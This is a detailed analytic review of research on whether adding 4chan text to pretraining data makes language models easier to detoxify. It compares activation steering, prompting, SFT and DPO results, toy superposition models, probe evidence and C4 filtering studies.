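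The clean copy may therefore be unusually hard to steer. Its training text came from a single word-filtered crawl, whereas developers train ordinary models on far more varied data. If the clean copy is unusually hard to steer, some of the 10% copy's advantage comes from comparing it with a weak baseline, and adding 4chan posts to a typical training set would help less than it did here. The evidence for this is weak because the two studies used different prompts, toxicity classifiers and training budgets.

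ITI is also no longer the strongest steering method. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that a newer method reduced toxicity more than ITI on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues improved ITI by adding a classifier that scales the shift for each token, leaving harmless text almost unchanged. At their fixed limits on damage, this lowered the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) from 16.50% to 11.79%. Such a classifier would reduce the damage to both 4chan copies, but perhaps by different amounts, so the matched-loss comparison could change in either direction.

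### Did ToxiGen supply the steering directions?

Li and colleagues do not state which labelled statements they used to find the directions for ITI. They may well have reused the 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen statements from their probe study of the attention heads, because ITI starts with probes on attention heads. They also trained some probes on Jigsaw comments, but those probes read the running vector between layers and not the separate heads.

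If the steering directions came from ToxiGen, the ToxiGen scores measure how well steering works on the kind of text it was fitted to. RealToxicityPrompts would then be a better measure of detoxification in general, and the 10% copy's lead is much smaller there.

Fitting to ToxiGen can't explain the whole ToxiGen lead, though. The clean copy presumably got its directions from the same statements, yet medium steering lowered its toxicity about as much on ToxiGen (32%) as on RealToxicityPrompts (34%). For the 10% copy, the reductions were 83% on ToxiGen and 69% on RealToxicityPrompts. To explain the whole lead, the choice of data would have to help the 10% copy more than the clean one.

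The prejudices in ToxiGen are also common on /pol/, so the 10% copy may well have formed especially clear directions for them. If so, the improvement would be real but would not extend to every kind of toxicity.

The statements used to fit the directions may also overlap with the 3,000 test prompts. Li, Patel and colleagues avoided this problem in their truthfulness experiments by splitting the questions in two and testing each half with directions fitted on the other. They also applied the finished directions, unchanged, to three other question sets, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Directions from one dataset can therefore work on another, at least for truthfulness.

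Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues went further, fitting their steering to sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and measuring toxicity on prompts from a different dataset. To run the same check on the 4chan models, researchers would fit the directions on each test set and measure toxicity on the other. This would require no new pretraining and would show how much of the gap between 18 points and 4 comes from the choice of data.

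### The detoxifying prompt

This doubt does not apply to prompting, which involves no fitted directions. Li and colleagues gave the models a short instruction to be respectful, unbiased and inclusive, follow ethical guidelines, and avoid toxic content, stereotypes and misinformation. A base model treats the instruction as text to continue, and the instruction makes some continuations more likely than others.

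With the prompt, the clean copy scored 32.12 on ToxiGen and the 10% copy scored 29.07. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 31.00 and 24.84. Both copies had a loss of 2.62, so these comparisons need no interpolation. The 10% copy was less toxic by about 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts, whereas with steering its advantage was much larger on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the prompt lowered the clean copy's score by only 0.15 points and the 10% copy's by 21 points. If the 10% copy represents 4chan's writing style separately from that of ordinary web text, a formal instruction about ethics could make the 4chan style less likely, an effect it couldn't have on the clean copy, which has no such style.

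The prompt's formal style alone would bring the 10% copy down roughly to the clean copy's level. It ended lower than the clean copy on both tests, which suggests that 4chan text also helped the model respond to the meaning of the instruction. The 3-point difference could easily be noise between training runs, but the 6-point difference is harder to dismiss as noise. Both results come from one wording of one prompt. Testing a formal sentence of similar length on an unrelated subject would show how much of the effect comes from style alone.

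For a developer, the prompted 10% copy is not clearly better than a clean copy with weak steering. They score 24.84 and 24.83 on RealToxicityPrompts, and their losses differ by only 0.01. The prompted 10% copy does better on ToxiGen, by 7 points, and is simpler to set up, but if the prompt is missing, it is the more toxic of the two models.

### Labels in the pretraining data

MEDA and INST also put text in front of the prompt, but they prepare the model for it during pretraining. On ToxiGen, MEDA scored 22.02 and INST scored 18.99, closer to the weakly steered 10% copy than prompting came. They barely helped on RealToxicityPrompts, where INST scored 30.09, about 3% below the untreated clean copy.

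Prabhumoye and colleagues had much better results with INST on the same prompts. They trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a broad mix of web pages, books and other text. They divided this corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and 4.14% scored 0.5 or higher. For INST, they labelled 90% of these toxic and 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1 non-toxic, which left about 65% of the corpus unlabelled. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell by about 61%. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by 17%.

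Part of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement, since a score over single continuations isn't directly comparable to the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. The baselines also differ somewhat from the originals. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as adding the actual toxicity score to each sentence and prompting with "toxicity: 0". Prabhumoye and colleagues originally used only two values, 0.1 and 0.5, left most samples untagged, and prompted with 0.1.

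The choice of training text may matter more. Li and colleagues do not say which text they labelled for these baselines. If it was C4 alone, the models were trained on very few passages labelled toxic and had little chance to learn what the label meant. The 10% copy, by contrast, was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan text.

A fairer test would add INST labels to the 10% mixture. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that keeping toxic text and labelling it worked better than removing it, which agrees with the case for exposure but suggests that labels matter too. If the labelled 10% mixture did better than the unlabelled one, developers would have reason to combine the two methods. If not, exposure alone would be enough, as Li and colleagues propose.

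## Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Li and colleagues also tested two treatments that change the model's weights, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), on the five copies pretrained on 0% to 20% toxic text. All five were about equally toxic after SFT, but after DPO the 10% copy was far less toxic than the clean one.

### How SFT and DPO work

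SFT uses the same next-token training as pretraining. For a prompt x and an example answer y, it lowers the loss

L = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. The examples contain only answers to copy, never answers to avoid.

For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

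Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. With a larger β, the model can reach the same loss with a smaller departure from the frozen copy.

At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside σ becomes 0.3 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.42, with β at 0.3. The loss then falls to about 0.51.

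### The training data

None of the five datasets targeted toxicity. For SFT, Li and colleagues used Tulu V2, a general set of instructions and answers, followed by OpenHermes-2.5, WebInstructSub and Code-Feedback. The last two cover science, mathematics and programming. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a large and varied set of answers ranked using AI feedback.

Li and colleagues don't report their training settings, but they cite AMD-OLMo, a one-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD, whose recipe uses the same datasets in the same order. AMD (2024) ran DPO on the model after SFT. If Li and colleagues did the same, their DPO scores show the combined effect of both methods.

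The recipe also uses a lot of text for models trained so briefly. AMD lists three passes over about 0.66 billion tokens of Tulu V2 and three over about 7 billion tokens of the other sets, for a total of roughly 23 billion tokens. That is more than the 20.1 billion tokens of clean text in pretraining. The counts may include padding, which is filler added to bring short examples up to a fixed length, so the real amount could be much smaller. Still, if Li and colleagues followed the whole recipe, SFT could have overwritten much of what distinguished the copies.

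### Results by toxic share

| Toxic share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

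Li and colleagues see the same smile-shaped curve here as with steering, though for SFT it is nearly flat. The 10% copy is less toxic than the clean copy by 1.7 points on ToxiGen and 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, but its loss is 0.03 higher. The sampling error is about 1 point, so these differences could be noise.

The DPO leads, 11.4 points on ToxiGen and 16.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, are far too large to be sampling error. However, the table has no error bars, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the scores average the two pretraining runs per mixture or come from one. Chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because scores on both tests fall steadily as the toxic share of the pretraining data rises from 0% to 10%.

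These results don't show whether 10% or 15% toxic text is better, because the two copies never differ by more than 0.6 points in this table. On ToxiGen, the 15% copy does best after both SFT and DPO, whereas steering worked best at 10%. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% copy does best after both SFT and DPO. The table leaves out the 25% copy.

The untreated scores add something that the comparison between treated copies hides:

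| Copy and test | Untreated | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ToxiGen | 41.40 | 39.27 (−5%) | 38.86 (−6%) |
| 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | 49.50 | 37.62 (−24%) | 27.45 (−45%) |
| Clean, RealToxicityPrompts | 31.15 | 28.00 (−10%) | 29.67 (−5%) |
| 10% 4chan, RealToxicityPrompts | 46.08 | 25.78 (−44%) | 13.02 (−72%) |

SFT lowered the 10% copy's toxicity considerably, but mostly by removing the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had added. Training on thousands of polite, formal answers plausibly made the 4chan style less likely, much as the detoxifying prompt may have done. DPO lowered the 10% copy's toxicity well below the clean copy's, which a change of style alone would not explain.

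If DPO started from the SFT models, its effect is the difference between the last two columns. By that measure, DPO barely changed the clean copy's toxicity on ToxiGen and raised it by 1.7 points on RealToxicityPrompts. It lowered the 10% copy's toxicity by 10 points on ToxiGen and 13 points on RealToxicityPrompts.

### DPO and steering at equal loss

DPO raised the loss by 0.11 in both the clean copy and the 10% copy, so the 10% copy's lower toxicity did not come with extra damage to the model. After DPO, the 5% copy had a slightly lower loss than the clean copy and was less toxic on both tests.

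A developer with a clean model isn't limited to DPO, however. Steering worked much better on the clean copy, and linear interpolation between its settings gives an estimate at a loss of 2.73, where the 10% copy ended up after DPO:

| Model, at a loss of 2.73 | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy, steering (estimated) | 27.8 | 20.0 |
| 10% copy, steering (estimated) | 13.0 | 17.8 |
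| 10% copy, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 |

The 10% copy with DPO has no real lead over the steered clean copy on ToxiGen, but leads it by 7 points on RealToxicityPrompts. Much of the gap between the 10% and clean copies after DPO is therefore due to how little DPO reduced the clean copy's toxicity.

The pattern across the two tests is also the reverse of the pattern for steering, where the lead was larger on ToxiGen. Like prompting, DPO involves no fitted directions, so the benefit of 4chan text can't come only from how Li and colleagues fitted the steering directions.

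### Whose model is the clean baseline?

The 0% rows also appear in the main results table as the "supervised finetuning" and "DPO" baselines. Li and colleagues introduce these baselines by saying that they evaluate the Olmo-1B models that undergo this training, citing AMD-OLMo in the same sentence. A reader could take this to mean that the 0% rows come from AMD's released models.

That would make the comparison unreliable. AMD pretrained its model on 1.3 trillion tokens from Dolma, a broad mix of sources. This is about 65 times as much text as the clean copy was trained on, and it comes from a different collection. Any difference between the 0% and 10% rows could then come from these other differences in pretraining data.

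AMD's published ToxiGen scores don't support this reading, because they measure how accurately the models classify ToxiGen statements, not how toxic their output is. AMD gives 39.04 for its SFT model and 39.68 for its DPO model, which are close to the 39.27 and 38.86 in the 0% rows only by coincidence.

The losses suggest that the 0% row is Li and colleagues' own clean model. A model with 65 times as much pretraining should predict web text clearly better than the copies trained on 4chan data, even after the same fine-tuning. But the 0% row's loss is only 0.01 lower than the 5% copy's after SFT, and it is 0.01 higher after DPO. This evidence is indirect, and only Li and colleagues could confirm which model they used.

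The trend doesn't depend on where the 0% row came from. AMD did not train on the 4chan mixtures, so the other four rows must come from Li and colleagues' own copies. In those rows, toxicity after DPO still falls by 6.5 points on ToxiGen and 6.8 on RealToxicityPrompts as the share of 4chan text rises from 5% to 10%. Without the 0% row, the evidence would still support using more 4chan text over less, but it wouldn't show how either compares with using none.

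### Why might DPO gain more than SFT?

The finding that DPO bypasses toxic mechanisms without removing them helped inspire the 4chan series, but it comes from a single small model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT2-medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. Its feed-forward layers add stored vectors to each token's running vector, and some of these stored vectors make toxic words more likely. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences and trained the model on them with DPO. Its average toxicity score on especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

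The toxic vectors hardly changed. Small changes across the earlier layers shifted the running vector so that it triggered the toxic vectors less often. When Lee and colleagues made seven of them ten times easier to trigger, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

Later work has largely superseded that account of the mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on GPT2-medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Setting only the activations of the most toxic neurons to their values after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium but only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons, about half of which pushed the model away from toxicity and half towards it.

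Yang and colleagues imitated the result without training the language models. They trained a probe to detect toxicity, then changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, with each neuron's orientation relative to the probe's direction determining whether its activation went up or down. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, and text quality dropped slightly.

If DPO works by many small shifts along a toxicity direction, it is much like steering, and it should work better on a model in which that direction is more distinct, as Li and colleagues predict for steering. SFT has no frozen reference model to keep the model near its starting point. Lee and colleagues conjecture that such training can make larger, more local changes, for instance in the last layers. Those changes might depend less on how the base model represents toxicity. This would fit the flat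 SFT results, but Li and colleagues did not examine the copies' internals after either treatment.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tests part of this idea more directly in a small experiment. The base version of Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe on the model's own activations picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and these became the pairs for DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs. Information that a probe can read from a model is therefore enough to guide DPO. This makes it plausible that a clearer internal concept of toxicity could help, although the 4chan series did not use a probe to choose pairs.

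Wehner and Fritz also trained new probes after DPO to see whether toxicity was still readable. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.926 after DPO with one probe and 0.770 after DPO with the classifier. Ordinary DPO may therefore weaken the representation somewhat rather than only bypass it. They ran only one seed and tested 100 prompts, too few to tell 11% from 14%. Their SFT results have little bearing on the 4chan series because they fine-tuned on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%.

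A simpler explanation for the gap between the methods is that DPO includes rejected answers, so the model also learns what to avoid. A copy whose pretraining included 4chan might recognise more of what was wrong with them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answers matters most, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. However, they studied DPO in general, and the rejected answers could matter more for toxicity.

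### Would pairs aimed at toxicity change the result?

UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs that differ mainly in toxicity, which may be why DPO lowered the clean copy's toxicity by only about 5%. Lee and colleagues lowered GPT2-medium's toxicity by 54% with pairs built for the purpose, and Yang and colleagues used the same kind of pairs to get reductions of 50% to 62% in their four models. The studies used different prompts and toxicity classifiers, but those differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

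With targeted pairs, then, the clean copy might improve a lot and the 10% copy's lead might shrink. The other models' results suggest that a typical web corpus may already contain enough toxic text for DPO to work well. They don't show that exposure is useless, because those models were presumably pretrained on some toxic text too. Lee and colleagues released their pairs, so running DPO with them would need no new data or pretraining. Running DPO directly on the base models as well would separate its effect from that of SFT.

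Li and colleagues did not train the treated copies any further, so it is unknown whether the 10% copy would stay less toxic than the clean copy after later fine-tuning. Completely undoing the DPO training, as Lee and colleagues did in GPT2-medium, would raise the 10% copy's RealToxicityPrompts score from 13 back to about 46, but the clean copy's only from 30 to 31.

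## Small-model and probe evidence on why exposure might help

Li and colleagues attribute these results to toxicity having a more distinct internal direction in models trained on more toxic text. Their evidence comes from a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences and from probes on two of the Olmo copies. These experiments address whether exposure makes a concept more distinct, but they don't test whether that distinctness makes the concept easier to remove.

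### How concepts come to share directions

Many concepts, or "features", seem to correspond to directions in the space of a network's activations, which has one dimension for each number in the activation. A space with m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, and a language model must represent far more than m concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can get round this limit by using directions that overlap, which they call superposition. Their networks squeezed n features into m numbers and then tried to recover them:

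x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the n feature values, the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. When two directions overlap, activity in one feature changes the value read for the other. This interference does little harm if each feature is usually absent, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

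In one experiment close to the argument about toxic text, they varied how often one of five equally important features occurred. Training moved the other features' directions away from that feature's direction when it was more frequent, and closer when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best network didn't store it at all. A rare concept can therefore be missing rather than tangled up with others. Toxicity can't be missing from the clean Olmo copy, though, because steering made that model less toxic.

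Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping a feature depend on details of the toy model such as its activation function and training objective.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found the same effect of frequency in a larger toy model, where rare features overlapped more than frequent ones. The paper also examined four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. The typical overlap shrank roughly as 1/√m, where m is the model's width. At Olmo-1B's standard width of 2,048, that would be about 0.02, on a scale where 0 means two features are at right angles and 1 means they point in the same direction. Tokens are much simpler than a concept like toxicity, but the figure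 suggests that a real model is far less crowded than the toy ones.

Frequent features do not always end up further apart, either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that, in a small model of word statistics, the 522 most frequent words shared space in a way that used the correlations between them. For the other 4,073 words, the model either filtered out interference or made them nearly orthogonal. Some overlap between common concepts may be useful to the model, and more data would not necessarily remove it.

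### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If a feature's entanglement is 0.8, moving the activations one unit along its direction also moves them 0.8 units along some other feature's direction. The absolute value counts opposite directions as interference too, because steering away from one feature means steering towards the other.

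The score counts only a feature's largest overlap with any other feature. A feature that overlapped by 0.2 with a hundred others would score better than one that overlapped by 0.5 with a single other, though steering the first might do more damage.

When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. A result called the Welch bound gives a lower limit for the largest overlap among N directions in M dimensions:

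√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

For three directions in a plane, this is √(1/4), or 0.5, the cosine of the 60° angle between three evenly spread lines. The toy experiment has 12 features in 4 dimensions, which gives

√[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)] = √0.182 ≈ 0.43

Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as the lowest average entanglement possible in their set-up, but twelve directions in four dimensions cannot reach it. Liu and colleagues note that an arrangement in M dimensions can reach this bound only if it has at most M(M + 1)/2 directions, which is 10 when M is 4. Twelve directions can reach 0.5, for example by combining the four coordinate axes with the eight lines whose coordinates are all plus or minus one half, so the true minimum is above 0.43 and at most 0.5.

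### The toy experiment

The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for stepping through a set of symbols in a loop. All three chains used the same four symbols in different orders. One might run A, B, C, D and back to A, and another A, C, B, D. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues count each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers whose running vector has only four numbers. The training data came from three chains, one of which supplied less data than the other two. They varied the amount from that chain and trained ten networks with different seeds on each dataset. They then fitted probes to find each feature's direction and calculated its entanglement.

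Features from the two well-supplied chains served as the control group. Li and colleagues put the natural level of entanglement in such a small space at about 0.8. The rare chain's features started out more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the control group's average as the chain supplied more data.

This supports the claim that exposure makes a concept more distinct, but the effect is small. Entanglement can't exceed 1, so if the control level was about 0.8, the drop was at most about 0.2. Even a feature that was well represented in the training data overlapped heavily with another, far above the theoretical minimum. Steering it by one unit would still have shifted the other feature by about 0.8 units, instead of something closer to 1. Li and colleagues did not report steering the toy network, so the expected reduction in side effects remains untested even there.

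The features also may not have had to overlap. According to the caption of the paper's illustration, there are more chains than dimensions, but there are three chains and four dimensions. Overlap is unavoidable only if each of the 12 sequences needs its own direction. The paper describes averaging the probe directions over the vocabulary, which could leave one direction per chain, and three directions fit into four dimensions without overlap. In that case the Welch bound would not apply, and the high entanglement would need another explanation, such as the chains sharing all their symbols.

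### Frequency and linear representations in real models

Evidence from full-sized models comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, a study that Li and colleagues describe their own work as extending. It covers factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. For each relation, Merullo and colleagues looked for one linear map that turns the model's activations for a subject into its activations for the answer:

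o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer for the same relation, such as "guitar", and measured how often the edit worked.

They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the pretraining data. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the success rate of the edits correlated strongly with these counts (r = 0.82). Average success rose above 90% once the subject-answer pairs in a relation had appeared about 1,000 times for that model, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The threshold was the same early and late in training.

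Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models with different frequencies was too expensive. The 4chan series did involve retraining, so the two studies are complementary. However, a good linear map shows only that a relation has a simple form inside the model, not how much it overlaps with other relations, so the Merullo study supports only part of the proposed mechanism.

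The thresholds are also too low to explain why a model would need two billion tokens of 4chan. Four thousand toxic passages of 50 tokens each total 200,000 tokens, or about 0.001% of the clean copy's training data. C4 very probably contains more toxic text than that, even after its word filter. If toxicity behaved like a single fact, the clean copy would already represent it well.

But toxicity is more like a large set of associations, each linking a group with an insult or stereotype. Many of these could be too rare in C4 to pass a threshold but common enough on /pol/ to pass it. It is unknown whether thresholds for facts apply to such associations. When Merullo and colleagues tested eight commonsense relations, the correlation fell to 0.42, possibly because counting word pairs is a poor way to count mentions of less factual ideas.

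One of their relations also shows that a model can know something without representing it in this simple form. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars after five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model's ability to recognize toxicity in a yes/no test is therefore weak evidence about how it represents toxicity.

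### Probes on the Olmo copies

Li and colleagues examined the representation more directly by probing every attention head. They used 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human toxicity ratings, holding back about 1,792 for testing. They compared only two models, the clean copy and the one trained with 25% 4chan text.

Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 25% copy (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The interval must be in percentage points, since a difference in accuracy can't exceed 1 as a fraction. A single probe with an accuracy near 75% has a sampling error of about one point on 1,792 statements, so the difference is only visible when averaged over many heads.

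ITI steers only the heads with the most accurate probes, so the best heads matter more than the average. Li and colleagues report that the 25% copy had more heads with high accuracy, which they describe as a fatter right tail in the distribution, but they show this only in charts. They steered 30 heads in each copy, and readers could have judged how much better suited the 25% copy was to steering if they had also reported the average accuracy of each copy's 30 best heads.

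The confidence interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Its sample is the heads, so it is evidence that these two networks differ, but it leaves out how much the difference would vary if someone trained both networks again. Heads in the same network are also not independent of one another. The reported p-value of 0.0002 does not quite fit the interval. An ordinary test with an interval this narrow would give a far smaller p-value, so the two figures probably come from different calculations.

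The 25% copy's extra training tokens and its familiarity with the prejudices in ToxiGen could each account for part of the gain.

### The tokens nearest to the toxicity direction

In a second test, Li and colleagues looked for the words closest to each model's toxicity direction. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it predicts the tokens whose vectors best match its final activations. The team trained new probes on the running vector at each layer, this time with Jigsaw's comments, and took the direction from the most accurate layer. They listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to that direction. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic for the clean copy and 11 for the 25% copy.

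The lists are noisy. The clean copy's list includes "gnu", "WorldCat" and "lava", and the 25% copy's list includes "nearby", "helm" and "Bool". Li and colleagues do not mark which tokens they counted as toxic, and several are debatable. "Gay" appears on the clean copy's list and "Jew" and "Jews" on the 25% copy's, though these words name groups and are not in themselves insults. Their presence suggests that both directions partly track mentions of minorities, which is also a known fault of the Perspective API.

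The 25% copy's list contains more everyday terms of abuse and disapproval, such as "stupid", "worst" and "mock": 11 out of 50, against 6 in the other list. Chance often produces a gap of this size, and the comparison uses only one direction from each model.

### Does a readable concept steer better?

Li and colleagues conclude that the toy result generalizes to Olmo-1B. However, they measured entanglement in the toy network and probe accuracy in Olmo-1B, and a probe can detect even a highly entangled concept with perfect accuracy.

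Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and politics (0.8, 0.6), so their entanglement is 0.8. A probe with the weights (0.6, −0.8) gives a score of 0 for politics and 0.6 for toxicity, so it detects toxicity without error however political the text is. But each unit of steering along (1, 0) would still push the model 0.8 units along the politics direction.

Newer work makes the same point with data. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, examined six instruction-tuned models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset they measured how well the activations for opposite answers separate:

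SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the difference between the two average activations, and the denominator is the total spread within the two groups. They compared this ratio with steerability, which is how steadily the model's preference between two answers shifts as the steering gets stronger. The correlation was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for about 58% of the variation.

That supports using probes as a sign of steerability. But Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew the true feature directions. In that data, separation correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated steering direction matched the true one, and at −0.01 with how much the true directions overlapped. A researcher could therefore use good separation to tell that they had found the right direction, but not to tell how entangled that direction was.

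This suggests a different explanation for the 4chan results, that exposure might make the toxicity direction easier to estimate from a few thousand labelled statements, even if the direction overlaps with other concepts as much as before. A developer who uses steering could see much the same benefit. But easier estimation could not explain the 10% copy's lead after prompting or DPO, because neither method uses an estimated direction.

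Whether separation predicts steering depends on how researchers measure the two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that separation predicts reliable steering, even when measured along the direction of a logistic-regression probe. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship (r = −0.045) across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured separation as the size of the difference between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread within each group, and a large difference means little if both groups are widely scattered. They also scored how strongly the steered text showed the trait, not how much steering had changed it. The positive results therefore seem more relevant to probe accuracy than this null result.

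All three studies compare different behaviours within a model, while the 4chan series compares one concept across models with different training data, so a rule that holds for the first comparison may not hold for the second. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured only the choice between given answers, and they warn that better separation might make steering more effective but harm fluency. The entanglement account predicts less damage from steering, but the losses after strong steering suggest the opposite.

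### The rebound above 10%

Toxicity after treatment falls as the toxic share of the pretraining data grows to 10%, then rises, while recognition of toxic statements keeps improving up to 25%. If more exposure makes toxicity more distinct, and distinctness makes it easier to remove, toxicity after treatment should have kept falling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that too much toxic text can make a model harder to steer, and they leave the relationship between frequency and steerability to later work.

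Since they probed only the two extremes, nobody knows whether probe accuracy peaks at a 10% toxic share or keeps rising until 25%. A peak at 10% would fit the steering results. A steady rise would mean that some other factor, such as higher starting toxicity, outweighs the better representation at high shares.

Elhage and colleagues also found that a toy network with too few dimensions for its features may merge two that always occur together into one direction, and that this becomes more likely as the features become more frequent. Abuse and forum style often occur together on 4chan, so a model trained on enough 4chan text might merge them. Steering would then remove the forum style along with the abuse but have less effect on toxic text written in other styles. This is speculation, and a language model has far more dimensions than a two-dimensional toy network.

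Researchers could measure entanglement without new pretraining by fitting directions for toxicity and a few dozen unrelated concepts in the existing models for each of the six mixtures, then comparing the overlaps. Each attention head in the standard Olmo-1B outputs 128 numbers, so two random directions would typically overlap by about 0.09. If the entanglement account is right, toxicity's overlaps should be well above that level in the clean copy and clearly lower in the 10% copy. Including forum style among the concepts would show whether its direction merges with toxicity's as the share of toxic text rises.

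## Filtering experiments with classifier-flagged text

Li and colleagues added toxic text from one forum to web text that contained little of it. Most developers instead have to decide whether to delete the toxic pages already in a web corpus. If exposure makes models easier to detoxify, a model trained on the unfiltered corpus should start out more toxic than one trained on the filtered corpus, but end up less toxic after both are detoxified in the same way. Filtering studies tend to compare the two models only before detoxification, so they don't test the second part of this prediction.

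### Filtering C4 and then detoxifying

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, was an early exception, published four years before the 4chan series. The team trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, the corpus that Li and colleagues used as their clean text. One model had access to the full corpus. For the other three, the team removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. All four models trained for the same number of steps.

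The experiments included two treatments that do not change the model's weights. In the simpler one, here called resampling, the model writes up to four continuations and a separate classifier scores each for toxicity. The user gets the first one that scores below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none does. The other treatment, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), is a form of steering. It trains a linear classifier to predict toxicity from the model's activations, then shifts the activations towards lower predicted toxicity while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

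The table gives the percentage of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| C4 documents kept | Toxic prompts: untreated | Toxic prompts: resampling | Toxic prompts: PPLM | Non-toxic prompts: untreated | Non-toxic prompts: resampling | Non-toxic prompts: PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87 | 31 | 76 | 44 | 5 | 25 |
| 85% | 63 | 16 | – | 28 | 2 | – |
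| 57% | 56 | 13 | – | 20 | 2 | – |
| 22% | 41 | 8 | 37 | 17 | 1 | 9 |

The filtered models were less toxic than the unfiltered one both before and after treatment, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with 4chan text. Using both treatments together did not change the order, with the unfiltered model scoring 23% on toxic prompts and the most heavily filtered one 8%.

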